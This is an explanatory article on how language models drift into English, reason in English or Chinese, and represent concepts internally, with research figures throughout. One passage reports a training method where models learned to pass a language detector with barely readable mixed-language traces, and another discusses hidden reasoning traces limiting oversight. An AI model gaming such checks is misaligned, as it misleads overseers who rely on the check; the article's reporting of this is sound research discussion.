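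The pattern has exceptions. On DuReader, when the question and the passages were both in Arabic, 32.3% of Llama's wrong-language answers were in English. For Qwen2.5 7B, the other model tested, the share fell to 24.4% in one combination of Arabic and Russian.

Many of these failures are also less serious than a whole answer in English. When Li and colleagues sorted the drifted answers by type, between 55% and 74% differed mainly in how they wrote a name, such as leaving it in another language's spelling. A Chinese speaker who asks who directed a film and gets the name in Latin letters can fairly complain, but can probably still use the answer.

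For Russian questions, adding four worked examples in Russian nearly doubled the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, from 0.193 to 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unexpectedly, it also lowered the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to longer reasoning, which gives the model more opportunities to change language.

These results are hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues because the experiments used different models. The pull towards English appeared in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are small models from 2024, and the Llama 3 family was already prone to answering in English without any foreign passages. Kim and colleagues found that larger models didn't switch back to English, but they didn't test those models with search results, which may also pull them towards English.

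### When an irrelevant sentence changes the language

In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stray sentence in another language affects how models respond to English questions. An effect would suggest that English is not the only language that attracts models. The researchers put a sentence in Spanish, Hindi or Chinese before 500 English trivia questions and tested five small models released in 2023 and 2024. The sentence stated, in its own language, that it was unrelated to the question and that the model should ignore it.

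With the Hindi sentence, Llama 3.1 8B used Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, in 58.2% of its answers, even though the question was in English and nobody had asked for Hindi. None of the other four models, including a smaller Llama with the same tokenizer, did this more than 1.2% of the time. The Chinese sentence never led Llama 3.1 8B to answer in Chinese characters. Meta lists Hindi but not Chinese among the languages the model supports, and Marwah and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fluent in a language before a stray sentence can make it switch to that language.

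Their broader conclusion, that stronger multilingual models may be more at risk, is based on one model and one language. The test would also have missed answers in Spanish, because it looked for foreign scripts and Spanish shares its alphabet with English.

The Hindi sentence mostly made the other models more likely to answer that they didn't know. Qwen2.5 3B did so for 35.2% of the questions without the sentence and 73.0% with it. Unrelated English text also had this effect. When Marwah and colleagues used an English paragraph from Wikipedia instead, Qwen declined 99.8% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B declined 80.6%.

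### Right answers that count as wrong

The Hindi answers also exposed a problem with the scoring. Marwah and colleagues used exact matching, a common method in which a program compares each answer with a list of accepted ones. The program marks "Colombia" in Devanagari wrong because it doesn't match "Colombia" in Latin letters. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong answers rose from 41.6% to 71.0% when the Hindi sentence was present. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the sentence had made the model invent facts.

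Marwah and colleagues then read all 291 answers that contained Devanagari. The model had answered 148 of these questions correctly without the Hindi sentence. In 120 of those 148 cases, the new answer was still correct and only the script had changed. The other 28 were real mistakes. Counting the 120 as correct brings the rate of wrong answers down to 47.0%:

$$\frac{355 - 120}{500} = 0.47$$

The sentence did lower the model's accuracy, by 5.4 percentage points, but the scoring caused about four-fifths of the apparent drop. Whether the model changed language at all is debatable for one-word answers, since a place name in Devanagari may be the same name in different letters.

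The same problem affects tests in which models drift into English. Li and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with a reference in the language of the question, so a correct answer in English scored lower. When they translated the drifted answers back into Chinese, Llama 3 8B's overlap score for Chinese questions with English passages rose from 0.182 to 0.263. An accuracy gap between English and another language can therefore include correct answers in the wrong language, and readers can't tell how many from a single score.

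### What developers say should happen

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses a case in which an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) has written "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", but a user then writes in French.

The instruction could mean that the operator wanted formal language and didn't think about French speakers, or that the operator wants English whatever language the user writes in. Askell and colleagues want Claude to work out which is more plausible. If the rest of the system prompt doesn't help, they suggest that Claude might reply formally in both English and French. A bilingual answer is clumsy and would fail the Language Confusion Benchmark's line-level test, but it avoids the worst outcome under either reading.

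Operators may also fix the response language. The constitution gives this as an example of a restriction they can impose, which implies that users can otherwise change the language. Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, so an instruction on a web page to reply in English should not change the language of a French conversation. This rule doesn't cover the drift that Li and colleagues measured, because those passages influenced the language without containing any instruction to change it.

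Anthropic used to have a simpler rule for its own apps. According to its *System prompts*, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 said that Claude always responds to users "in the language they use or request", and the Sonnet 3.7 version gave French and Icelandic as examples. The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, have no such rule. Neither do the more recent ones in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), last updated in September and November 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Perhaps the newer models answer in the user's language without a reminder. The old rule wouldn't have settled the cases that Kim and colleagues tested, since a person who writes six messages in Spanish and one in English has used both languages.

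Those last two pages have German and Indonesian titles, but the prompts on them are in English. Someone who writes in German in the Claude app is therefore probably adding a German message to several pages of English instructions. In nearly every non-English conversation, the model's input contains more than one language from the start, though the user never sees the English part.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), models should follow instructions from developers and users except in certain categories, such as requests that could cause serious harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to "the letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. Where nobody has stated a preference, the model uses a default, which OpenAI describes as a "best guess" that users and developers can override.

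In the formal English example, the operator's instruction literally requires English, though its intent may not. When a Spanish conversation ends with an English question and nobody has given an instruction about language, the model has to guess which language to use. Kim and colleagues removed that ambiguity with a system prompt telling the model to match the language of the user's latest message. Under Anthropic's constitution, published shortly after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Claude should follow a harmless operator instruction like this one. In their test, Opus 4.5 failed to follow it more than nine times in ten after the user switched to English.

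## Do reasoning models think in English, and does it help them?

When asked a question in another language, most of the reasoning models that researchers have been able to inspect think in English. Some think in Chinese, and questions in a few languages, particularly Russian, are exceptions. Thinking in English helps with hard mathematics, where making a model reason in the user's language can reduce its correct answers by a third or more. On easier questions the drop is often small, and some models show none.

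Almost all of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download and whose traces are visible. Many of the studies also test the same family of smaller models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on traces from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if each had tested different models.

### Why the trace and the answer can differ

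*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning traces, often tens of thousands of tokens long, in which the model tries an approach, abandons it and checks its own results. The model can draw on all of this text when it writes the answer.

Developers usually teach this kind of reasoning in two stages. They first train the model on questions with worked traces, and good traces are scarce outside English and Chinese. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. This check doesn't favour a Thai trace over an English one, because an answer such as 60 is the same in both languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that this is why models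 tend to answer in the user's language after reasoning in a mixture of others.

### Which languages models reason in

In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates algebra, arithmetic and logic problems in 14 languages from translated templates. They measured how often a model's reasoning and answer were both in the language of the question. Their sample problems don't mention which language to reason in, so this is close to a test of the default reasoning language.

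| Reasoning and answer in the question's language, % | English | Chinese | Russian | German | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 100.0 | 92.8 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 99.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 98.2 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B before post-training | 92.2 | 72.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 | 63.8 | 48.5 |

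Qwen3-14B scored zero in all 11 languages other than English, Chinese and Russian. Dobler and colleagues read its traces for those languages and found that the reasoning was usually in English. The highest score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b outside English was 11.1%, in Spanish. Gemma 3 4B, which isn't a reasoning model and works through problems in its ordinary reply, mostly kept to the user's language.

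The last row suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation. Before post-training, Qwen3-14B stayed in German about three-quarters of the time. Afterwards it never did, but its average accuracy across the 14 languages had risen from 16.0% to 64.1%. So the model seems to have gained most of its ability to solve these problems during the same stage of training in which it began switching to English. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version probably writes shorter solutions and has fewer chances to change language.

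Asking a model to reason in a particular language often doesn't work either. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on XReasoning, a set of 370 questions in 11 languages. It combines grade-school word problems (MGSM), problems from an American mathematics competition (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each prompt named the language to think in. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used the requested language in 94.0% of its reasoning traces on the word problems but only 46.3% on the competition problems.

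The results also varied greatly by language. The table shows which languages the model used on the competition problems when it was asked to reason in the language of the question.

| Language of the question and the request | Requested language, % | English, % | Chinese, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| German | 96.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Thai | 41.7 | 16.0 | 35.7 |
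| Swahili | 25.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | 8.8 | 0.5 | 80.2 |
| French | 3.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |

French has far more training text than Bengali, yet the model almost never reasoned in French. Qi and colleagues saw the same failure in the full-size DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't only a weakness of small models.

For Japanese, the model fell back on Chinese. The two languages share many characters, which may make it easy to switch between them, but that can't be the whole reason, because about a third of Thai traces also came out in Chinese. Qi and colleagues point out that English and Chinese are the most common languages in these models' training data. A model can have two fallback languages, and which one this model used depended partly on the question. When it was given a German question and asked to think in Japanese, 56% of the traces were in English and 41% in Chinese.

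The figures for individual languages probably depend on how each study was set up. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the same DeepSeek model a similar instruction on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. French again made up little of the text in the French traces, only 5%, but Bengali made up just 17% of the text in the Bengali traces. The studies used different questions, instructions and language detectors, and any of these could explain the difference in the Bengali results.

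### Traces in several languages

Many traces aren't in one language from start to finish. Wang and colleagues measured the mixing by identifying the language of each line and calculating the entropy of the result, where $p_l$ is the share of lines in language $l$:

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

The entropy is zero when every line is in the same language, and it rises as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. When the prompt was in English or Chinese, the reasoning stayed mostly in that language. Prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese produced more mixed reasoning, often including English, Chinese or both. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when prompted in Arabic.

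Harder tasks led to more language mixing. For the same model, average entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces also increased mixing. Llama 3.3 70B's entropy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 0.07 before that training to 0.23 after it.

A trace written entirely in English scores zero entropy even if the question was in Hindi, so low entropy doesn't mean that a trace is in the user's language. In elementary mathematics, Qwen3-32B had the lowest entropy of the ten models that Wang and colleagues list. The most likely reason is that it reasons consistently in English, given what Dobler and colleagues found in smaller Qwen3 models.

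### When the answer slips too

The language a model reasons in only sometimes affects the language of its answer. One of the German puzzles in Dobler and colleagues' collection has a colour as its answer. Qwen3 models sometimes solved it in English and then answered "green" instead of "grün". The program that checks the answers marked this wrong, so the models lost a point for not translating the answer, even though they had solved the puzzle.

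Reasoning models can answer in the wrong language more often as problems get harder. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* tested five reasoning models and three non-reasoning models on mathematics problems in eight languages, at four levels from school exercises to the hardest olympiad questions. The prompts told the models to think and answer in the language of the question. In four of the five reasoning models, the share of answers in the right language fell by at least 30 percentage points from one level to the next in several languages. For example, OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 77.6% of the easiest Chinese problems in Chinese, but only 13.9% of those one level up. None of the non-reasoning models had a drop that large.

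Size may account for part of this. The four models that failed have at most about seven billion parameters, and the reasoning model that didn't fail, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, is much larger. Even on the hardest problems, it answered in the right language at least 90% of the time for all eight languages, although it never reasoned in Arabic when the question was in Arabic.

The clearest comparison is between two versions of Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model. On the hardest problems, the reasoning version fell below 90% in six of the eight languages, and the ordinary version in one. This points to reasoning training as the cause, at least in small models. Letting the models choose their own reasoning language didn't solve the problem, as the reasoning version of Phi-4-mini then fell below 90% in seven languages.

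### Does English reasoning improve accuracy?

To measure how much performance a model loses by reasoning in the user's language, researchers first have to make it reason in that language. Qi and colleagues did this by inserting a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the user's language, at the start of the trace and letting the model continue from there. This worked far better than an instruction because the model tends to continue in the language of the preceding text. On the competition problems, the share of traces in the requested language rose from 46.3% to 97.9% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

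Its accuracy fell by a third on the competition problems, from 25.5% to 17.0%, and from 40.3% to 33.4% on the science questions. It rose slightly on the grade-school problems, from 70.2% to 71.7%, though the model had already been using the requested language for most of those. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition problems fell by more than half, from 17.4% to 8.3%. Larger models lost less accuracy, but Qi and colleagues still found a clear drop on the harder tasks at every size.

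When someone asks a question in Swahili, a model might misunderstand it, or understand it but reason badly in Swahili. To separate these two problems, Barua and colleagues compared how models did when the question and the reasoning were both in English, when only the reasoning was in English, and when both were in another language. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the harder AIME competition problems. With both the question and the reasoning in English, the model scored 94.6% on MATH-500 and 42.3% on AIME.

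| Accuracy, % | MATH-500, reasoning in English | MATH-500, reasoning in the question's language | AIME, reasoning in English | AIME, reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4 | 89.2 | 45.7 | 31.0 |
| Chinese | 96.0 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 24.3 |
| Japanese | 93.2 | 77.6 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Latvian | 93.6 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 12.7 |
| Telugu | 90.2 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 71.4 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 0.3 |
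| Average of nine languages | 90.4 | 62.0 | 40.1 | 15.9 |

When the model reasoned in English, it did about as well on French, Chinese and Latvian questions as on English ones, so it evidently understood them. On Swahili questions, it lost accuracy even when it reasoned in English. Reasoning in the question's own language lowered accuracy everywhere, especially on harder problems. Larger models still had this loss, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoning in any of the nine other languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one working entirely in English.

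### Is it English, or the training?

These gaps don't show that English is a better language for mathematics, because Barua and colleagues trained the model in the table on 20,000 reasoning traces that were all in English. A model trained to reason at length only in English will do it best in English. That would also explain the poor result in Chinese, even though Qwen models have had a great deal of pretraining in that language.

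The same study shows that training can greatly change the gap between reasoning in English and in other languages. After identical English training, Qwen2.5-7B kept 35.8% of its English accuracy on MATH-500 when it reasoned in the other languages, while Qwen3-8B, which was pretrained on 119 languages instead of 29, kept 65.6%. Extra pretraining on mathematics in English and Chinese widened the gap. It slightly improved Qwen2.5's average results with English reasoning, but accuracy fell from 67.2% to 21.2% with French reasoning and from 76.2% to 39.8% with Chinese reasoning, even though the extra text included Chinese.

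Zhao and colleagues tested the quality of the traces more directly by swapping them. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model grade-school problems in Telugu, along with the traces it had written for the Chinese versions, and asked it to go straight to the answer. Its accuracy in Telugu was 87% with the Chinese traces, while its accuracy in Chinese fell to 40% with the Telugu traces. So the model understood the Telugu problems well enough, but its reasoning in Telugu was weak.

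The researchers then translated the Telugu and Swahili traces into English before swapping them. The model usually did better with the translations than with the originals, although the steps were meant to be the same. This suggests that English helps the model use a trace as well as write one. But machine translation may also have helped by tidying up clumsy wording.

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena*, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 4.5% of the easiest Swahili problems and 35.7% of those one level harder. Accuracy normally falls as problems get harder. But the model reasoned in Swahili on 89.9% of the easiest problems and only 1.9% of the harder ones, so it probably did better because it mostly stopped reasoning in Swahili. The same happened in Telugu, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9%.

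Chinese can be as useful a fallback as English. Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a chosen script during the reasoning trace, then let the model answer freely. Allowing only the Latin alphabet or only Chinese characters improved accuracy on logic puzzles by as much as 110%. The method can't separate English from other languages in the Latin alphabet, such as French, but the gain from Chinese characters makes it unlikely that English is uniquely suited to reasoning.

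### Where the advantage disappears

Reasoning in the user's language lowers accuracy less consistently on questions that don't need long calculations. Zhao and colleagues also started the trace in the user's language on their general-knowledge questions. Averaged over the 14 languages other than English, three of the largest models lost little or no accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.5% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 60.6% to 62.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 67.5% to 70.2% for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which gained 10 points in Hindi and 11 in Spanish. Qwen3-14B, however, lost about 11 points on average, and its accuracy in Yoruba fell from 42% to 20%.

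In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, to solve grade-school math problems in different languages. On average it did better when it answered in Chinese than in English, and it often did better still when it could choose the language.

They then trained the model on attempts in several languages at once. Its average accuracy on English questions across four tests rose from 63.9% to 70.6%, compared with 66.8% when the same kind of training used only English attempts. Wu and colleagues argue that a model finds more ways to solve a problem when it tries it in several languages, which may explain the difference.

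The length of the reasoning seems to explain much of the disagreement. Barua and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on short solutions, where most of the gap between languages came from misunderstanding the question. They report evidence that how much performance drops outside English depends on how long the reasoning is, though reasoning in the user's language sometimes did better. Short solutions to word problems resemble ordinary text, which exists in many languages, but people write almost nothing like a 20,000-token trace full of false starts and corrections, and models have mostly learned to produce such traces from English examples.

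### Rewarding models for staying in the language

Developers can reward a model for keeping its trace in the right language. DeepSeek did this for R1 to reduce language mixing and reported a drop in performance, according to Wang and colleagues. They also cite a study of logic puzzles in which unmixed answers were more accurate, so the effect may depend on the task.

*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) lists several newer projects that use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization to keep reasoning in the user's language. The model makes $n$ attempts at the same problem, and attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward lies from the group's average:

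$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Suppose an attempt earns one point for a correct answer and one for a trace in Japanese. Training then treats a correct answer with an English trace and a wrong answer with a Japanese trace as equally good, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. If every attempt is in English, none earns the language point, and it has no effect on $A_i$. The reward can therefore strengthen Japanese traces only if the model already produces them occasionally.

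Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, ran into this second problem when trying to train a model to always reason in Japanese. The training began with example traces in Japanese, followed by separate rewards for the right format, a Japanese trace and a correct answer. After 4,000 steps, only 6 of Qwen-3-8B's 192 traces contained any Japanese, and after 15,000 steps the number was still 6, all on tasks that had asked for Japanese output.

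Jinnai then applied the method to Swallow, a version of the same model further pretrained on a large amount of Japanese text. Within a few hundred steps, every trace counted as Japanese, even when the whole task was in English. A trace needed only one character of hiragana, a script used only for Japanese, to count, but the printed examples are in Japanese throughout.

On most of the English-language tests, the resulting model, CAT-Thinking, did about as well as models that reason in English. It did worse than them on the Japanese versions of the mathematics and science tests, a drawback for Japanese speakers, who are the people most likely to want a Japanese trace. Jinnai suspects the cause is the training mixture, in which most of the problems were in English even though the traces weren't.

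CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, did worse than Swallow on two tests of Japanese culture. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, compared with Swallow's 88.3%, and 85.8% on the second test, compared with Swallow's 97.9%. It also did worse on moral questions written by English speakers and translated into Japanese, so the most likely cause is general forgetting after training on mathematics and code. The experiment doesn't settle whether Japanese reasoning could help on cultural questions with better training.

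After the training, 84.8% of CAT-Thinking's traces opened with an unrequested question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. This odd side effect adds nothing for a Japanese reader.

A reward for language can also fail because the model learns to pass the test without doing what the test is meant to measure. M-Thinker, a recent training method, checks that the trace is in the user's language and adds a second reward based on how closely another AI model judges the trace to match the model's own English reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that this often produced poorly written traces containing many Chinese and English words. These traces had just enough of the user's language to pass the detector. A score of 100% on a coarse detector therefore doesn't guarantee that a user could read the trace.

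Some projects avoid the detector. *Show Your Work in Swahili* describes a reward based on how much of the trace's text overlaps with a reference solution in Swahili, with added points for a correct answer. A trace padded with English would overlap less. The drawback is that every training problem needs a Swahili solution.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, rewarded agreement between languages instead. The model translated each English problem into several languages and attempted every version many times. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share of all the attempts, so no answer key was needed. If 80% of the attempts gave 42, the reward for 42 was log 0.8, or about −0.2, while the reward for an answer given in 5% of attempts was about −3.

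On grade-school problems, this raised average accuracy by 7.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model trained and by 21.7 points for the largest. The largest reached 76.9%, compared with 75.6% for a version trained to reason at length in English, which used about three times as many tokens. On easy mathematics, then, training on long English reasoning isn't the only way to improve results in other languages. But this reward depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the trace in a language the user can read.

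### What a readable trace is worth

The language of the trace hardly matters to someone who only wants the result of a calculation, so English reasoning is the better choice for them whenever it is more accurate. The language matters much more to a student who wants to learn the method, or to a doctor or engineer who needs to check it. Qi and colleagues argue that a trace is useful for oversight only if its reader understands the language. A Telugu speaker who doesn't read English can't spot an error in an English trace, even if the final answer is in Telugu.

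Making a model reason in the user's language lowers accuracy most for low-resource languages. Qwen3-8B loses about five points of accuracy on MATH-500 when it reasons in French and 60 points when it reasons in Telugu. Its Telugu reasoning leads to wrong answers most of the time, so it isn't much use even to someone who can read it easily.

Translating the English trace for the user afterwards might avoid most of this loss. The swapping experiments by Zhao and colleagues give this idea some support, because traces remained useful to the model after machine translation. However, those traces were translated into English, and a user would need them translated from English. Long traces are also expensive to translate, and a user could mistake a translation error for a reasoning error.

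A readable trace is also only worth checking if the answer depends on it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of a trace and measured how often the model repeated the false number as its answer. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 12% of cases in English and between 40% and 61% in the ten other languages. The researchers conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English, but this model may instead have been better at detecting an obvious mistake in English. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, copied the number about as often in English as in other languages, and Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language.

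### The same answer for different reasons

Even when a model shows its working in the user's language, that working may differ from one language to another. For *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), Sun, Mei and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same questions in seven languages and asked for step-by-step solutions. They compared the solutions for each pair of languages, keeping only cases where both final answers were correct.

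Their main measure matches each step in one solution with the most similar step in the other. They scaled it separately for each language pair, so that 0 is the similarity of sentences about unrelated questions and 1 is roughly that of a sentence and its translation. The average ranged from 0.502 to 0.629, depending on the model and the test. The order of the steps differed even more. A cruder method that compares whole solutions gave 0.770 to 0.857, making the solutions look much more alike than they were. Bilingual readers' judgements of whether two solutions used the same reasoning agreed better with the step-by-step measure.

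A model can solve the same problem in different ways even in one language. To account for this, Sun and colleagues reworded the questions in English. In every comparison, solutions to two English wordings of a question resembled each other more than an English solution resembled its counterparts in other languages. So the language of the question changes how the model solves it.

The size of the difference is harder to judge, because the measure of how well the steps match must be picking up some differences in wording. Its scores were lowest where each solution states the final answer, even though that answer was the same in both. Sun and colleagues treat low scores as a sign that the solutions diverge, without assuming that either is wrong. Still, a teacher who approves the model for a class in Hindi after checking an English explanation has not checked the one the class will see.

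### Models that hide their traces

Sun and colleagues studied the steps that users can see, which aren't necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer. A model could do its hidden reasoning in English and then write an explanation in Hindi. Similarly, a summary of hidden reasoning in the user's language doesn't show that the reasoning was in that language. When commercial models hide their traces, outsiders can measure accuracy and the language of the answer, but they can't tell whether the model reverted to English in between.

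Open models are only weak evidence of which language commercial models reason in. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned almost entirely in English in Dobler and colleagues' test, but OpenAI's larger commercial models may or may not have been trained in a similar way. Wang and colleagues read the traces of one commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which is now well over a year old. It mixed languages more than any of the open models, with an average entropy of 0.84 on college mathematics, while none of the others exceeded 0.40.

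It is also unclear whether the best current models would lose accuracy by reasoning in the user's language. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the penalty shrank as model size increased, and it was largest on problems that were difficult for the models. Today's leading models are far stronger than any in these experiments, so competition problems that a 32-billion-parameter model couldn't solve in Thai may be easy for them in any language. The penalty could have disappeared, or it could remain on harder problems that nobody has yet tested in Thai.

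## Do models compute internally in English?

When researchers decode the middle layers of a model that is working in another language, they often find English words. The effect is strong in models trained mostly on English and weak or absent in some trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Experiments that alter a model's internal state suggest that it uses concepts shared by several languages, so the English words don't necessarily mean that it translates a question into English, answers it there and translates the answer back. In models trained mostly on English, these concepts are probably closer to English than to other languages. It is unclear how much closer, because different ways of measuring the internal language give different results for the same model.

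### What the logit lens calculates

Each layer corrects a vector called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix $U$, which has one row for each entry in the token list, to give every token a score. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

The logit lens, which a writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two steps to $h^{(j)}$, the hidden state after an earlier layer $j$:

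$$P_j(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(U h^{(j)}\right)$$

The calculation is possible at every layer because all hidden states have the same number of entries. But the result may not be meaningful for earlier layers, because training adjusts the model to predict the next token well from the last hidden state, not from earlier ones.

A token scores highly when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as that token's row in $U$. Softmax then magnifies the differences, so a token that scores three points higher than another is about 20 times as probable. A hidden state only slightly closer to "flower" than to 花 can therefore look almost entirely English through the lens.

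### From *fleur* to "flower" to 花

Wendler and colleagues began the *fleur* prompt for Llama 2 with four French words and their Chinese translations: *vertu* (virtue) and 德, *siège* (seat) and 座, *neige* (snow) and 雪, *montagne* (mountain) and 山. The fifth line contained *fleur* and stopped where 花 should come next. They built prompts like this from 139 Chinese words. Because each word and its English translation were single tokens, they could use the lens to read the probability of each at every layer.

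The lens produced no readable answer in the first 40 of the largest Llama 2's 80 layers. The entropy of its predictions there was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a random choice among 32,000 tokens. Between layers 41 and 70, the entropy fell to one or two bits, and the English word was much more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

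The smaller Llama 2 models went through the same sequence, and so did all three sizes when filling in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English instead of after it. With German, French and Russian words, English still tended to come first. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer caused this difference, since all the Chinese words had their own token and many of the German, French and Russian words didn't.

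This looks a lot like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues resist that conclusion because of a second measurement, which they call token energy. It compares the angle between the hidden state and the token rows $u_t$ with the angles between the token rows themselves:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{t,t'}\,\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

A value of 100% would mean that the hidden state is as close to the tokens as the tokens are, on average, to each other. The value was around 20% until layer 70 and rose to about 30% as the Chinese word replaced "flower". So in the layers where the lens gives "flower" a very high probability, most of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the token scores, and the lens doesn't show that part.

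Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where the hidden state represents the idea of a flower, together with context and the language to write in. The English word ranks highest because English tokens lie nearest to the concepts, a closeness they attribute to the amount of English in training. They write that "the model's internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", though the concepts are biased towards English.

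Two explanations fit this result. On the pivot account, the model forms the English word and its later layers work from that word. On the concept account, the later layers work from the meaning, and "flower" appears only because the logit lens converts that meaning into a token. The logit lens can't distinguish between the two, because "flower" should appear in the middle layers either way.

### English in ordinary sentences

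Single-word translation is an unusual task. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to models writing whole sentences. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, and it continued by describing the calm water of the lake and then the sun. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but not for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

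They then had each of four models write 720 sentences, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. For nouns and verbs, it often had. In Llama and Aya, it seldom had for prepositions, articles and conjunctions. Either account could explain this, since a word like *du* has little meaning of its own and no exact English counterpart.

| Model | Languages in training, as Schut and colleagues count them | Mandarin words that passed through English, % |
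|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 1 | 71 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 5 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 8 | 55 |
| Aya 23 35B (Cohere) | 23 | 41 |

The models trained on more languages relied less on English. Aya is also the only one of the four whose developers list Mandarin as a training language, so its low figure might reflect training on Mandarin more than multilingual training in general. But training on a language doesn't always reduce reliance on English. Llama 3.1 officially supports French and German but not Mandarin, and its figures for French and German (57% and 58%) were slightly higher than for Mandarin.

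Some of this is an artefact of spelling. "Water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so when the lens shows it, nobody can tell which language it belongs to. Schut and colleagues mark such cases separately, and none arise in Mandarin. The researchers also suggest that smaller models use English more, and they count Mixtral 8x22B as small. That classification is doubtful, because Mixtral has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 70B, although it uses only some of them for each token.

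One example complicates the idea that the model translates word by word. As Llama continued a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, the English word "growing" appeared in the lens several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb *kweken*. The lens was therefore picking up more than the next word in English, and the early "growing" may have been part of a plan for the sentence.

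### Steering with English vectors

Reading a hidden state shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. One way is steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state while the model is writing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v, \qquad v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

This $v$ pushes the text towards love, and $\gamma$ sets how hard. Schut and colleagues built a dataset of 72 target words, with example sentences for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and computed steering vectors from the sentences. They then used the vectors to try to make the models write about a topic, such as animals, in a given language. An attempt succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word without repeating itself or turning into nonsense.

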